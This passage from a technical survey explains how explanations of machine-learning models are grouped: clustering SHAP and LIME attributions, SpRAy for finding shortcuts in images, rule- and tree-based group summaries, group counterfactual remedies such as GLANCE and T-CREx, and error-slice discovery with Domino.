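where dₖ is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the decision to the centre of cluster k. This is meant to avoid abrupt changes for people near a boundary. If the bank had one cluster centred on pure debt and one on pure credit history, applicant G, with attributions of 0.25 and 0.15, would belong 55% to the first and 45% to the second. That looks reasonable, but the percentages are not shares of the reason. Applicant H, whose score has nothing to do with credit history, would still belong 27% to the credit-history cluster.

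### When most of the columns are noise

A real attribution matrix may have hundreds or thousands of columns. Most explanations are sparse, meaning only a few attributions are large and the rest are close to zero. Small errors in the many near-zero attributions can add up to more than the true difference between two explanations.

Chan and colleagues tested this on their artificial data set of 10,000 points, half decided by feature A and half by feature B. They explained the points with LIME and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers between 0 and 0.5 to the attribution matrix. They used k-means to split the points into two clusters and compared the result with the true halves using the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of points that are either together in both groupings or apart in both.

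Adding more noise columns sharply reduced the accuracy of k-means and made it slower. Applying principal component analysis (PCA) first largely fixed both problems. PCA finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions leaves a much smaller matrix.

Suppose the typical attributions are (0.4, 0) in one half and (0, 0.4) in the other. The squared distance between the halves is then 0.32. Each noise column adds about 0.04 to the squared distance between any two rows, so 1,000 of them add about 42. This total varies by about 1.6 from pair to pair, which makes a difference of 0.32 hard to notice. With 10,000 columns, the noise adds about 417 and varies by about 5.

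PCA helps because the halves differ along a single direction. This difference produces a variance of 0.08 in that direction, while each noise column has a variance of 0.02, so PCA keeps the useful direction and drops most of the noise.

However, the test favoured PCA because the two groups were the same size and the noise in each column was independent. If only 1% of the decisions depended on feature B, the difference between the groups would produce a variance of about 0.003, which is less than that of a single noise column, so PCA would probably discard it. Using PCA to separate common reasons from noise can therefore remove rare reasons, including shortcuts that people are likely to miss when they read explanations one at a time.

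Plots of clusters call for similar caution. SUBPLEX shows each explanation as a dot on a two-dimensional map. To make the clusters easier to see, it places each cluster's members closer together, in part by shrinking some of the distances within a cluster by 30%. A wide gap between clusters on this map is therefore not independent evidence that they are distinct.

### Clustering SHAP values in census and medical data

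Lundberg and colleagues first demonstrated supervised clustering in 2018 on US census data. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year using XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They then explained the predictions for 2,000 people with SHAP and grouped the explanations using hierarchical clustering. Several groups stood out, and a different combination of features explained the predicted incomes in each.

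Cluster quality was measured by replacing the model's output for each person with the average for their cluster and calculating R², the share of the variation in outputs that these averages account for. R² is 1 when everyone has their own cluster, and it falls to 0 as the clusters merge into one. A good clustering keeps R² high for as long as possible during merging. Clusters of SHAP values did better than clusters based on an older attribution method for trees, both on the census data and on a data set linking gene activity to cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease.

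R² is a fair test of whether a cluster's members have similar outputs, but it doesn't test whether they share a reason. SHAP values add up to the output minus the baseline, so two people with the same attributions must have the same output, though people with the same output can have different attributions. The six applicants in the original example all scored 0.70, so putting them in one cluster would not lower R², even though it mixes two reasons. Grouping people by their scores and ignoring the explanations would maximise R².

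The following year, Lundberg and colleagues applied the idea to two medical models. For the mortality model, they used hierarchical clustering on the explanations for 14,407 people and found many groups whose members had a similar risk of death for similar reasons.

Their second model used 333 features to predict whether patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to end-stage disease within four years. They ran PCA on its explanations, without clustering. Two directions captured the main categories of risk factor, one including blood creatinine and the other the urine protein-to-creatinine ratio. They note that this matches clinical advice to measure both. When they ran PCA on the raw inputs, the result was much harder to interpret.

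PCA gives each explanation a position instead of assigning it to a group, which suits patients who have some of both kinds of risk. An analyst who clustered these explanations would need to count patients as well as visits. The data cover 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients, so a cluster of 27 visits might contain only ten people.

### One class reached by two routes

It is hard to judge clusters in medical data because nobody knows the correct grouping. Lin and Fukuyama therefore began their 2025 study with artificial data. They generated 1,500 points with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5, and assigned each point to one of three classes. Apart from small contributions from the other eight features, the scores for the first two classes were

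f₁ = 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁ + 4x₂
f₂ = 4x₁x₂ − 4x₁ − 4x₂,

while the third class always scored 0. The class with the highest score was the most likely.

If x₁ and x₂ are both positive, class 1 usually wins, and if both are negative, class 2 usually does. If they have opposite signs, class 3 wins. The outputs are identical at x₁ = 3, x₂ = −3 and at x₁ = −3, x₂ = 3, with f₁ and f₂ both equal to −36. At the first point, the positive x₁ counts against class 2 and the negative x₂ counts against class 1. At the second point, the two features swap roles.

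Lin and Fukuyama trained an XGBoost model that classified 90% of held-out points correctly. They computed each point's SHAP values with models that had not been trained on it, so that the explanations wouldn't reflect memorised noise. Each feature has one attribution for each of the three classes, which gave 30 columns. They then clustered the rows with HDBSCAN and plotted them with UMAP, which reduces many columns to a two-dimensional map and is designed to keep neighbours together.

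A map of the raw data showed no clusters, but the SHAP values formed four: one for class 1, one for class 2, and one for each of the two routes to class 3. A global feature ranking correctly put x₁ and x₂ at the top but couldn't have revealed the two routes. With finer settings, one of the clusters split again because a minor feature was strongly negative for some of its members. Four and five clusters are both defensible, and the choice depends on how small a difference the analyst cares about.

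They repeated the analysis with records of 2,422 people from a large Alzheimer's study. HDBSCAN found seven clusters, three of them mostly people with Alzheimer's. Two of these three had almost the same average prediction but different explanations. In one, an interview-based rating of dementia contributed 1.91 towards the Alzheimer's prediction and a short test of mental function contributed 0.22. In the other, the interview rating contributed 0.57 and the test contributed 1.21.

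Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups might benefit from different treatments. Doctors would need to test this hypothesis, since the clusters are weak evidence for it. The clusters show that the model relied on different measurements for different patients, which could happen even if all the patients had the same form of the disease.

Lin and Fukuyama's follow-up, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), gives further reason for caution. It compared the SHAP values of a single decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on three data sets, including MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

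| Data | Decision tree | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with two routes to class 3 | Four large clusters and many tiny ones | Four clusters | Four clusters |
| Alzheimer's study | Clusters that match the tree's endpoints | Several subgroups within each diagnosis | A continuous band from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, with normal patients apart |
| Handwritten digits | Clusters that match the tree's endpoints | Clusters that match the digits | Separate clusters for 5, 7, 8 and 9, with the rest merged |

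All three models revealed the two routes in the artificial data. On the Alzheimer's data, XGBoost and the neural network had similar accuracy (93% and 91%), but only XGBoost's explanations separated into subgroups. Lin and Fukuyama note that the structure of trees encourages clusters. A tree treats everyone on the same side of a threshold alike, while a neural network can respond gradually. The XGBoost clusters may well describe XGBoost correctly, but they don't necessarily correspond to types of patient. The comparison is imperfect because the neural network couldn't handle missing data and had records for only 737 people.

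Both studies used XGBoost on the same 2,422 people, but the 2025 analysis produced seven clusters, including three for Alzheimer's, and the 2026 analysis produced eight, including two for Alzheimer's. The contrast between patients judged mainly on the interview and those judged mainly on the short test appeared both times, but it was smaller in 2026. In one cluster the interview contributed 0.97 and the test 0.31, and in the other the interview contributed 0.58 and the test 0.84. The general contrast therefore looks more reliable than the exact clusters.

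On the digits, the neural network was the most accurate of the three models, at 98%, yet its explanations formed the least clear clusters. Lin and Fukuyama say this is because the network recognises strokes wherever they appear, while an attribution vector has a separate column for each pixel. If two people write the same digit slightly differently, the same stroke covers different pixels, so the two explanations look unrelated.

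### SpRAy: clustering heatmaps

Clustering heatmaps can work well when the thing a model relies on stays in roughly the same place. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method for this called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. An analyst applies it to one class of picture at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap with layer-wise relevance propagation for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size. They used a grid of 20 × 20, adding up the relevance within each square.
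3. Link each heatmap to its k most similar heatmaps, where k is the logarithm of the number of pictures (about 7 for 1,000 pictures). Set wᵢⱼ = 1 if either of i and j is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where W is the matrix of links and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
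6. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and look at examples from each one.

The jump, or eigengap, works because the Laplacian has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as the network of links has separate pieces. For example, if three of five heatmaps are all linked to each other and the other two are linked only to one another, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each piece.

Real clusters are rarely so separate. If one link joins the trio to the pair, the network is in one piece and only one eigenvalue is zero. But the eigenvalues are now about 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17, so the largest jump still comes after the second. Lapuschkin and colleagues show with artificial data that the jump disappears once clusters overlap heavily. In practice they used a normalised Laplacian, which let them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

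They applied SpRAy to the two image classifiers described earlier, the neural network and the one based on Fisher vectors. For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures, it showed four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in upright pictures
- detecting hurdles and other things found at riding events
- detecting a source tag in wide pictures

Two of the four clusters come from the source tag, which appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. These two clusters arguably reflect a single reason. They are separate because the heatmaps are all squeezed into the same square and then compared pixel by pixel, and squeezing gives the tag a different shape and position in upright pictures than in wide ones. The split does little harm here, because anyone who looks at the two clusters will see the tag in both, but it means that the number of clusters can't be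 taken as the number of reasons behind the model's decisions.

Clustering the pictures themselves did not work when Lapuschkin and colleagues tried it. The largest jump in the eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single cluster. The pictures were arranged mostly by colour and composition, and the tag covers too few pixels to affect either. The neural network's heatmaps for horses also formed one main cluster, as one would expect of a model that relied mostly on the horse and rider.

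The accuracy scores did not reveal the problem either. Average precision, a standard score for this task, was 80% on horses for the Fisher-vector classifier and 82% for the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the horse pictures by visible properties, such as brightness or the presence of a hurdle, and compared the models' performance on each group. The presence of a hurdle seemed to affect the neural network's performance, but its heatmaps were concentrated on the jumping horse and its rider. The horse's pose may have caused the difference, since pictures with hurdles tend to show horses from the front in mid-jump. An analyst who compared only the groups' scores might have concluded that the network relied on hurdles.

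SpRAy's most useful result was finding a shortcut the neural network used to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when checking by hand. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane heatmaps had large jumps, a sign of very different strategies within the class, and in one cluster the relevance lay along the padded edges of the pictures. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably, which is good evidence that the cluster reflected something the model used.

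The results for horses were similar with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, and with actual distances in place of simple links. However, both shortcuts were at the edge or in a corner, where this kind of comparison works best. A shortcut that appears in a different place in every picture would be harder to find, for the same reason that the strokes of handwritten digits were.

### Finding suspicious classes among a thousand

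The original version of SpRAy requires someone to look at the eigenvalues for each class. This is manageable for 20 classes but tedious for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) automated this step by scoring each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into clusters.

They start from the spectral embedding, a table of eigenvectors of the Laplacian in which each heatmap has one row of coordinates. They cluster the rows in several ways, for instance with different numbers of clusters. For each clustering C, they use Fisher discriminant analysis to calculate a separability R(C), which is high when the clusters are far apart compared with the spread inside them. The score for the class is the average over the set K of all the clusterings:

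τ = (1/|K|) Σ R(C).

An analyst can then rank the classes by τ and start at the top.

Anders and colleagues first tested the score on shortcuts they had planted. They made ten versions of the handwritten digits and trained a network on each. In each version, they coloured 20% of the pictures of one digit and left the rest white. To find out which networks relied on the colour, they coloured all the test pictures and measured how far accuracy fell below its usual 98–99%.

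The heatmaps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. The networks for five of those digits scored below 30% on the coloured pictures, so the warning was justified. The sixth network, for the digit 1, was less affected than expected from its high τ. The network for the digit 8 was the most worrying because it often misclassified coloured pictures as eights even though its τ was close to zero. An analyst who relied on τ would have missed this shortcut.

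On ImageNet, the researchers used VGG16, a well-known network. To check the ranking, they looked for shortcuts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a strong sign of a shortcut, but a low score did not rule one out. The researchers themselves decided what counted as a shortcut, and they acknowledge that this was partly subjective.

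Among the highly ranked classes, the laptop class had a large cluster of nearly identical computer-generated pictures of the same laptop, with different patterns on the lid. Many pictures of garbage trucks had the same watermark. Pictures of cartons had two different watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters in the corner. Some of the pictures labelled "stole" showed the garment on a mannequin, and the network relied heavily on the mannequin's head.

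Anders and colleagues also ran SpRAy on attributions to the network's intermediate layers, which respond to patterns less tied to particular pixels. For swimming trunks, the clusters were most distinct at one of these layers. The two clusters that contributed most to the score contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third-highest contributor, out of 32 clusters, consisted of pictures of men's upper bodies, which often appear alongside swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them. An analyst who looked only at the most distinct cluster would have missed this problem.

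## Describing a group by rules, simple models and shared remedies

A clustering algorithm returns a list of decisions. If the bank clusters its explanations and finds 200 refusals that depended on credit history, a loan officer can't tell from that list whether the next applicant belongs in the group. The bank could explain the new decision and find the nearest cluster, but the officer still wouldn't know what kind of applicant the cluster contains. A useful description gives conditions that a reader can check against a new case, and states what the model does when they hold.

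The simplest approach is to cluster the applicants first and then describe each cluster, for instance by training a decision tree to predict each applicant's cluster from their inputs, as Amoukou and Brunel did. But some clusters have no short description. If the credit-history cluster contains students, pensioners and recent immigrants, an accurate tree may need dozens of branches, and a shorter tree will put some people in the wrong group. The alternative is to consider only groups with short descriptions and look among them for groups whose members can share an explanation.

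### One simple model per subgroup

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining technique that searches for groups defined by a few conditions on the inputs. Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, applied it at Infologic, a French company whose business software runs on more than 1,000 servers. Using 170,000 incident reports from seven years, they trained a neural network to predict which of 30 teams should handle each incident. The network's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for a simple linear classifier.

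Their method, SplitSD4X, works like this:

1. For each report that needs an explanation, generate 250 similar artificial reports and get the network's output for them.
2. Put all the reports in one group and fit a single linear model that imitates the network on the reports and their artificial neighbours.
3. Try dividing the group in two at every value of every feature, and fit a new linear model to each half. Keep the division that reduces the total error most.
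4. Keep dividing groups in this way until there are K of them.

The total error is

L = Σₛ Σ_{o ∈ s} Σ_{o′ ∈ N(o)} Σᵢ (bᵢ(o′) − wₛᵢ(o′))²,

where s is a subgroup, N(o) contains report o and its artificial neighbours, bᵢ is the network's probability for team i, and wₛᵢ is the subgroup model's estimate of it.

Each subgroup has a set of conditions and a linear model. In a toy example, one subgroup contains weekend incidents whose reports don't include the word "java". Its model gives weights of 0.8 to "disk", 0.7 to "swap" and 0.4 to "full" as evidence for the technical team. The weights are the explanation, and an engineer can see from the conditions which reports it covers.

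Remil and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 reports. The F1 score for matching the network's first choice of team was 0.87 with 25 subgroup models and 0.88 with a separate model for each report. Engineers could therefore read 25 explanations instead of 2,000 with very little loss of fidelity.

Remil and colleagues chose the number 25 partly by judgement. Another split can never increase the total error, because both halves could keep the model they shared, so the error alone cannot determine when to stop. They stopped when further splits brought little improvement.

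They also checked whether the 25 models differed from one another. In 93% of the 300 pairs, the cosine similarity between the two models' weights was 0.4 or less, which leaves about 21 pairs with more similar weights. SplitSD4X only divides groups, so it can't rejoin two groups that have the same explanation but lie in different parts of the data. It may therefore produce more groups than there are reasons, as with SpRAy's two clusters for one source tag.

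### Rules over chosen features

MUSE, short for "Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations", describes groups entirely in rules. *How do I fool you?* (2019) explains that it uses "if-then" statements at two levels, where the outer rule describes a group and the inner rules describe how the model treats its members. For the invented bank, the result might be:

- **Applicants under 25:** if debt is above €15,000, predict default; otherwise predict repayment.
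- **Applicants aged 25 or over:** if there are more than two missed payments, predict default; otherwise predict repayment.

MUSE searches for rules that match the black box's outputs as closely as possible and are easy to read. It measures readability in seven ways, including the number of rules, since a smaller set is usually easier to understand.

Users may want to choose the features in the outer rules. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) gives the example of someone who wants to compare how a model treats patients over 50 and patients under 30. A general-purpose explanation might not mention age, but choosing the features guarantees an answer to the user's question.

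*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) measured the fidelity of MUSE's rules to neural networks. It was 0.88 on census data and 0.87 on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, but only 0.72 to 0.75 on three collections of text. Short rules about which words are present are probably a poor match for a network that reads words in order.

The rules can also be hard to compare. In the bank's rules, debt matters for younger applicants and missed payments for older ones, so a reader can't tell how debt affects applicants over 25. *Incremental XAI* (2024) makes this criticism of MUSE and similar methods, which describe each group well but don't help people remember or relate the groups.

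A more serious problem is that rules can have high fidelity without including the features the model uses. *How do I fool you?* modified MUSE to produce high-fidelity rules that include features its designers want and leave out features they prohibit. If a model used applicants' ethnicity, for instance, rules about postcode might match most of its outputs and make the model look acceptable. A good match shows that the rules predict the model's decisions, but it doesn't show why the model made them.

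### Merging single explanations into a tree

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020) presents MAME, a method that builds a tree of explanations from single decisions upwards. Each leaf explains one decision, and the root is a single explanation for the whole data set. Each level in between divides the decisions into groups, and a user can choose the level with a convenient number of groups.

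Let θᵢ be the list of weights that explains decision i. In its simplest form, MAME chooses all the explanations together to minimise

Σᵢ [ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) (f(z) − zᵀθᵢ)² + αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ ] + β Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂.

The first term is the same error that LIME minimises, where z is an altered copy of the input xᵢ and ψ is its weight. The term with αᵢ keeps the number of features small. The last term penalises differences between explanations, and wᵢⱼ sets the strength of that penalty for decisions i and j.

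When β is zero, every decision keeps its own explanation. As the algorithm gradually raises β, explanations merge. Suppose three decisions have one weight each, and these weights are 1, 3 and 9 when β is zero. If the error is the squared distance from those values and all the wᵢⱼ are 1, the first two merge when β reaches 2, and the third joins them when β reaches about 4.7. MAME then refits each group without the penalty, which gives a weight of 2 for the pair and about 4.3 for all three. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that linked explanations never move apart as β rises, so merged decisions stay together and the result is a tree.

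An analyst could instead compute LIME explanations first and then merge them with the same kind of penalty. This is simpler but doesn't ensure that the merged explanations still match the black box. On four classification data sets with neural networks, MAME had higher fidelity than this two-step method when the number of groups was small.

Ramamurthy and colleagues tried MAME on sensor readings from 2,500 oil wells, where a neural network predicted whether a pump would fail because of a physical defect. An industry expert looked at the level of the tree with four groups and found only two of them meaningful. Both contained mostly the same type of pump, but one consisted of pumps from two manufacturers with a better reputation. This is encouraging, since MAME had no information about which pumps should be alike. However, the researchers chose four groups because there were four prominent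 manufacturers.

The choice of wᵢⱼ can also affect which groups appear. On the public data sets, Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the decisions by the model's output and linked only neighbours in that order, assuming that decisions with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The six applicants who all scored 0.70 break this assumption because they have two kinds of explanation, which the links would make more alike. Experts who already know which cases should be alike can supply better links.

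MAME gives a new case the explanation of the most similar training case. It doesn't produce conditions for group membership, so a reader who wants to know what defines a group has to inspect its members.

### Splitting where a feature's effect varies

Regional effect methods start from a curve that shows how the output changes with one feature. To draw a partial dependence curve for x₁, an analyst sets x₁ to the same value for every instance, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values of x₁. Because the curve is an average, it can hide cases where x₁ raises the output for some instances and lowers it for others.

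Take a model whose output is x₁ if x₂ is positive and −x₁ otherwise. If a share p of the instances have positive x₂, the curve is

px₁ − (1 − p)x₁ = (2p − 1)x₁.

When x₂ is symmetric about zero, p is ½ and the curve is flat, which suggests that x₁ has no effect. Splitting the data at x₂ = 0 gives a line with slope +1 on one side and slope −1 on the other. If p were ¾, the average slope would be +0.5, which is wrong for every instance.

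An algorithm can find the split by drawing a separate curve for each instance and measuring how much the curves differ from their average. It then tries different splits and keeps the one that leaves the least variation within the two groups. If x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, splitting at x₂ = 0.5 leaves 67% of the variation, splitting at 0.2 leaves 33%, and splitting at 0 leaves none. Splitting on x₁ does not reduce the variation.

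Clustering SHAP values can miss this switch. Suppose x₁ is also symmetric about zero and independent of x₂. Then neither feature changes the expected output on its own, and SHAP gives each of them half of the final output. The points (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.5) both have an output of 0.8 and attributions of 0.4 and 0.4, so they would fall in the same cluster, although raising x₁ increases the output at one point and lowers it at the other. A SHAP value shows whether a feature's current value pushed the output up or down, not how the output would change if the feature increased. Plotting the SHAP values for x₁ against x₁ shows the difference, because the points form two lines with slopes of +½ and −½.

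*REPID* (2022) introduced a method that finds such regions for one feature and measures how strongly other features interact with it. Its test function, apart from random noise, is

f = 0.2x₁ − 8x₂ + 8x₂·[x₁ > 0] + 16x₂·[x₃ = 0],

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The slope of x₂ therefore depends on the other two features:

| | x₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 1 | −8 | 0 |
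| x₃ = 0 | +8 | +16 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average slope is +4, which is wrong in all of them. Splitting on x₃ removes 80% of the variance in the slope, and splitting each half on x₁ removes the rest. The order of the splits shows that x₃ interacts more strongly with x₂ than x₁ does.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* introduces GADGET, which extends this to several features at once and to other kinds of curve, including the plot of SHAP values just described. Another option, accumulated local effects, is more stable when features are strongly correlated. Partial dependence is unreliable in that case because setting one feature to the same value for everybody can create impossible instances, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

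GADGET works well when the instances fall into groups with similar effects within each group, and less well when an interaction is confined to a small part of the data. Splitting one feature at a time can also fail on a common kind of interaction. Suppose the output is x₁ when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −x₁ when they don't. If x₂ and x₃ are independent and symmetric about zero, splitting on either one at zero leaves equal numbers of +1 and −1 slopes on each side. The first split therefore brings no immediate benefit, and an algorithm that chooses splits on that basis may never make it, even though splitting on both features would separate the slopes perfectly.

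Like clusters of SHAP values, the regions describe the fitted model, and another model trained on the same data may have different ones.

### One change for many people

A group can also share a remedy, a change to the inputs that would reverse the model's decision for most of the group. Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) developed an early version in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, for biologists who wanted to know what distinguishes groups of cells. The researchers' method searches for one small list of changes to gene activity that would move cells from one group to another.

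They scored each change on correctness and coverage. Correctness is the share of moved cells that land in the target group, and coverage is the share of the target group that the moved cells resemble. A change that moves every cell into the same small part of the target group has perfect correctness but low coverage, because it misses much of what makes the groups different.

For people affected by decisions, the usual aim is to help as many as possible at a low cost. Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, measure a set of changes by three numbers:

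- **Size:** how many different changes the set contains.
- **Effectiveness:** the share of refused people for whom at least one of the changes reverses the decision.
- **Cost:** the average cost of the cheapest change that works, counting only the people who have one.

They use an example of two refused people to show why combining individual counterfactuals isn't enough. Each person has a change that is easiest for them. The best easy option for the pair is one of these changes, but it helps only one of them. The easiest change that helps both is a third one, which neither would have chosen alone, so an algorithm that only picks from a list of individual counterfactuals would never find it.

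The C-GLANCE algorithm starts with many small clusters of similar people and generates several possible changes for the centre of each. It repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, comparing both their inputs and their possible changes, until the chosen number of clusters remains. It then keeps the most effective change from each cluster, and anyone can pick from these changes. A related algorithm, T-GLANCE, builds a decision tree on features that the user selects and assigns one change to each branch, so a person can look up which change applies to them.

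Kavouras and colleagues compared both with earlier methods, allowing each four changes. The results for a tree-based model on one credit data set show how misleading a low cost can be:

| Method | Share helped | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 32% | 1.05 |
| Group-CF | 95% | 1.41 |
| T-GLANCE | 95% | 2.75 |
| C-GLANCE | 98% | 3.68 |

Fast AReS appears to have the lowest cost, but it leaves out two thirds of the people, and those it does help were probably already close to approval. Going from Group-CF to C-GLANCE helps another 3% of people but more than doubles the average cost. Across all the data sets and models, C-GLANCE matched or beat the other method on both effectiveness and cost in 39 of 72 comparisons, while the other method matched or beat C-GLANCE on both in only one.

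Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, use one method for individuals, groups and whole populations. It gives person n in group g the altered input

x′ₙ = xₙ + kₙd_g,

where d_g is a direction that the whole group shares and kₙ is how far this person has to go. If every person has a separate direction, the result is a set of individual counterfactuals. If everyone has the same direction, it is a global one. The algorithm chooses the groups, directions and distances together, and penalises unrealistic inputs and large numbers of groups.

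They varied the number of groups on HELOC, a data set of applications for credit secured on a home:

| Groups | Share helped | Average distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 99% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Adding groups barely changed how many people were helped or how far their inputs had to move, but it made the altered inputs more plausible, meaning more typical of people who get the wanted decision. In another test, penalising the number of groups reduced it from about 327 to 17. Everyone still got the wanted decision, and the average distance fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47.

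Each person in a group can still change by a different amount, so these results don't mean that a few fixed changes would suit everybody. Two applicants in the same group might both need to reduce their debt, the first by €2,000 and the second by €9,000. If the bank told both to reduce it by €2,000, the second would still be refused. If it told both to reduce it by €9,000, the first would repay €7,000 more than necessary. The number of groups should matter more for methods like GLANCE, where a change includes a fixed amount.

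Furman and colleagues also compared their method with GLANCE and the rule-based T-CREx. On data about law students, T-CREx required the smallest changes, with an average distance of 0.11, but worked for only 79% of people. GLANCE worked for 95% at a distance of 0.53, and their own method worked for everyone at 0.36. The three used different numbers of groups (about five, two and four), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grouping.

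### Rules for who needs which change

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, a method that finds remedies and describes the people each one suits. It first trains a decision tree to imitate the model. Each node of the tree gives a rule that covers a range of inputs, and T-CREx keeps the broadest rules for which the model gives the wanted output at least, say, 90% of the time. For each person, it then picks the rule that requires changing the fewest features. If rules tie, it picks the one that more people satisfy. A second tree summarises these choices as "metarules", which state who should follow which rule.

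On census data, T-CREx needed only two rules and five metarules to describe how people predicted to have a low income could get a high-income prediction. For example, the model would probably predict a high income for an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week if that person were married and had a degree. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours a week. The metarules make this difference between age groups easy to see, but getting married is not a sensible way to improve a prediction.

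In a diabetes example, one rule applied to 12 of the 23 patients whom the model classified as diabetic. It required a glucose level of 139.5 or below and an age of 30.5 or below. Six of the 12 already had low enough glucose, so they could satisfy the rule only by becoming younger. This shows someone auditing the model that age alone could change the prediction, but patients can't act on it. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that T-CREx has no way to rule out such changes. Raising the required success rate from 90% to 99% doesn't rule them out either, and it makes the rules narrower and harder to satisfy.

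REASONX, the tool by State and colleagues, lets users describe a group by expressing what they know about it as linear constraints, without listing any members. Suppose a decision tree assigns class 0 when x₁ + x₂ is below 5 and class 1 otherwise. If the user specifies only that x₁ is 2, REASONX derives that the class is 0 when x₂ is below 3 and that, with x₁ fixed, it changes to 1 when x₂ is 3 or more. This covers every possible instance with x₁ = 2, including those that never appeared in the data.

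REASONX's answers are exact if the model is a decision tree. For other models, REASONX uses a tree that imitates the model, so its answers are only as good as the imitation. It can check an answer by sampling 10,000 points from the region and running the original model on them. The sampling ignores correlations between features, so some points may combine feature values that never occur together in practice.

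When users ask REASONX for the smallest change that would reverse the decision for a partly specified group, it finds the closest pair of points on either side of the boundary. The result can be much smaller than the change some members of the group need. In the example, the smallest change for the group is close to zero because someone with x₂ just below 3 needs almost no change, but someone with x₂ = −10 would need to raise x₂ by 13.

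## Grouping errors that share a cause in the training data

The groups in the previous sections contain decisions with similar explanations or a common remedy, whether or not the model was right. Developers who want to repair a model need groups of errors, preferably ones that the same repair would fix. Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as taking a trained classifier and a set of labelled test examples and finding slices, which should be coherent groups of examples on which the model has low accuracy. Its example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors typically treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and such models have learned to rely on the drain, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. If the hospital's data don't record who has a drain, nobody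 can simply calculate the accuracy for those patients.

### Why low accuracy is not enough

An analyst could easily get a group with zero accuracy by putting all the model's errors together, but the group would probably mix errors with many unrelated causes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a method can also mislead by picking out errors too well. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the misclassified 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such pictures.

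Errors in the same group can have different causes and need different repairs. Suppose the invented bank finds a group of 100 refused applicants, of whom 80 would have repaid, so the model's accuracy for the group is 20%. The model was wrong about 40 of them because one branch had recorded payments late in the training data, and about the other 40 because the training data included very few self-employed people. Correcting the branch's records would fix only half of the errors, and an analyst who had looked at a few typical cases might not expect the rest to remain.

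Researchers define coherence differently. For Eyuboglu and colleagues, a slice is coherent if its members share a concept that people understand, such as "patients without chest drains". In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) require the errors to have the same root cause. A slice can meet either condition without the other. "Self-employed applicants" is an understandable group, but the model could be wrong about its members for several reasons. One fault in the training data could also cause errors on examples that seem to have nothing in common.

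### Grouping errors by learned representations

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, looks for examples that resemble each other and that the model gets wrong in the same way. It has three steps:

1. Convert each test example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model that gives pictures and text embeddings in the same space.
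2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, true labels and predictions.
3. Compare each group's average embedding with the embeddings of thousands of phrases, and use the closest phrase as the group's description.

In the second step, the likelihood of an example with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ is

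Σⱼ P(j) P(z | j) P(y | j)^γ P(ŷ | j)^γ,

where j is a group. If γ is zero, only resemblance counts. Raising γ gives more weight to the type of error, for instance by separating false alarms from missed cases.

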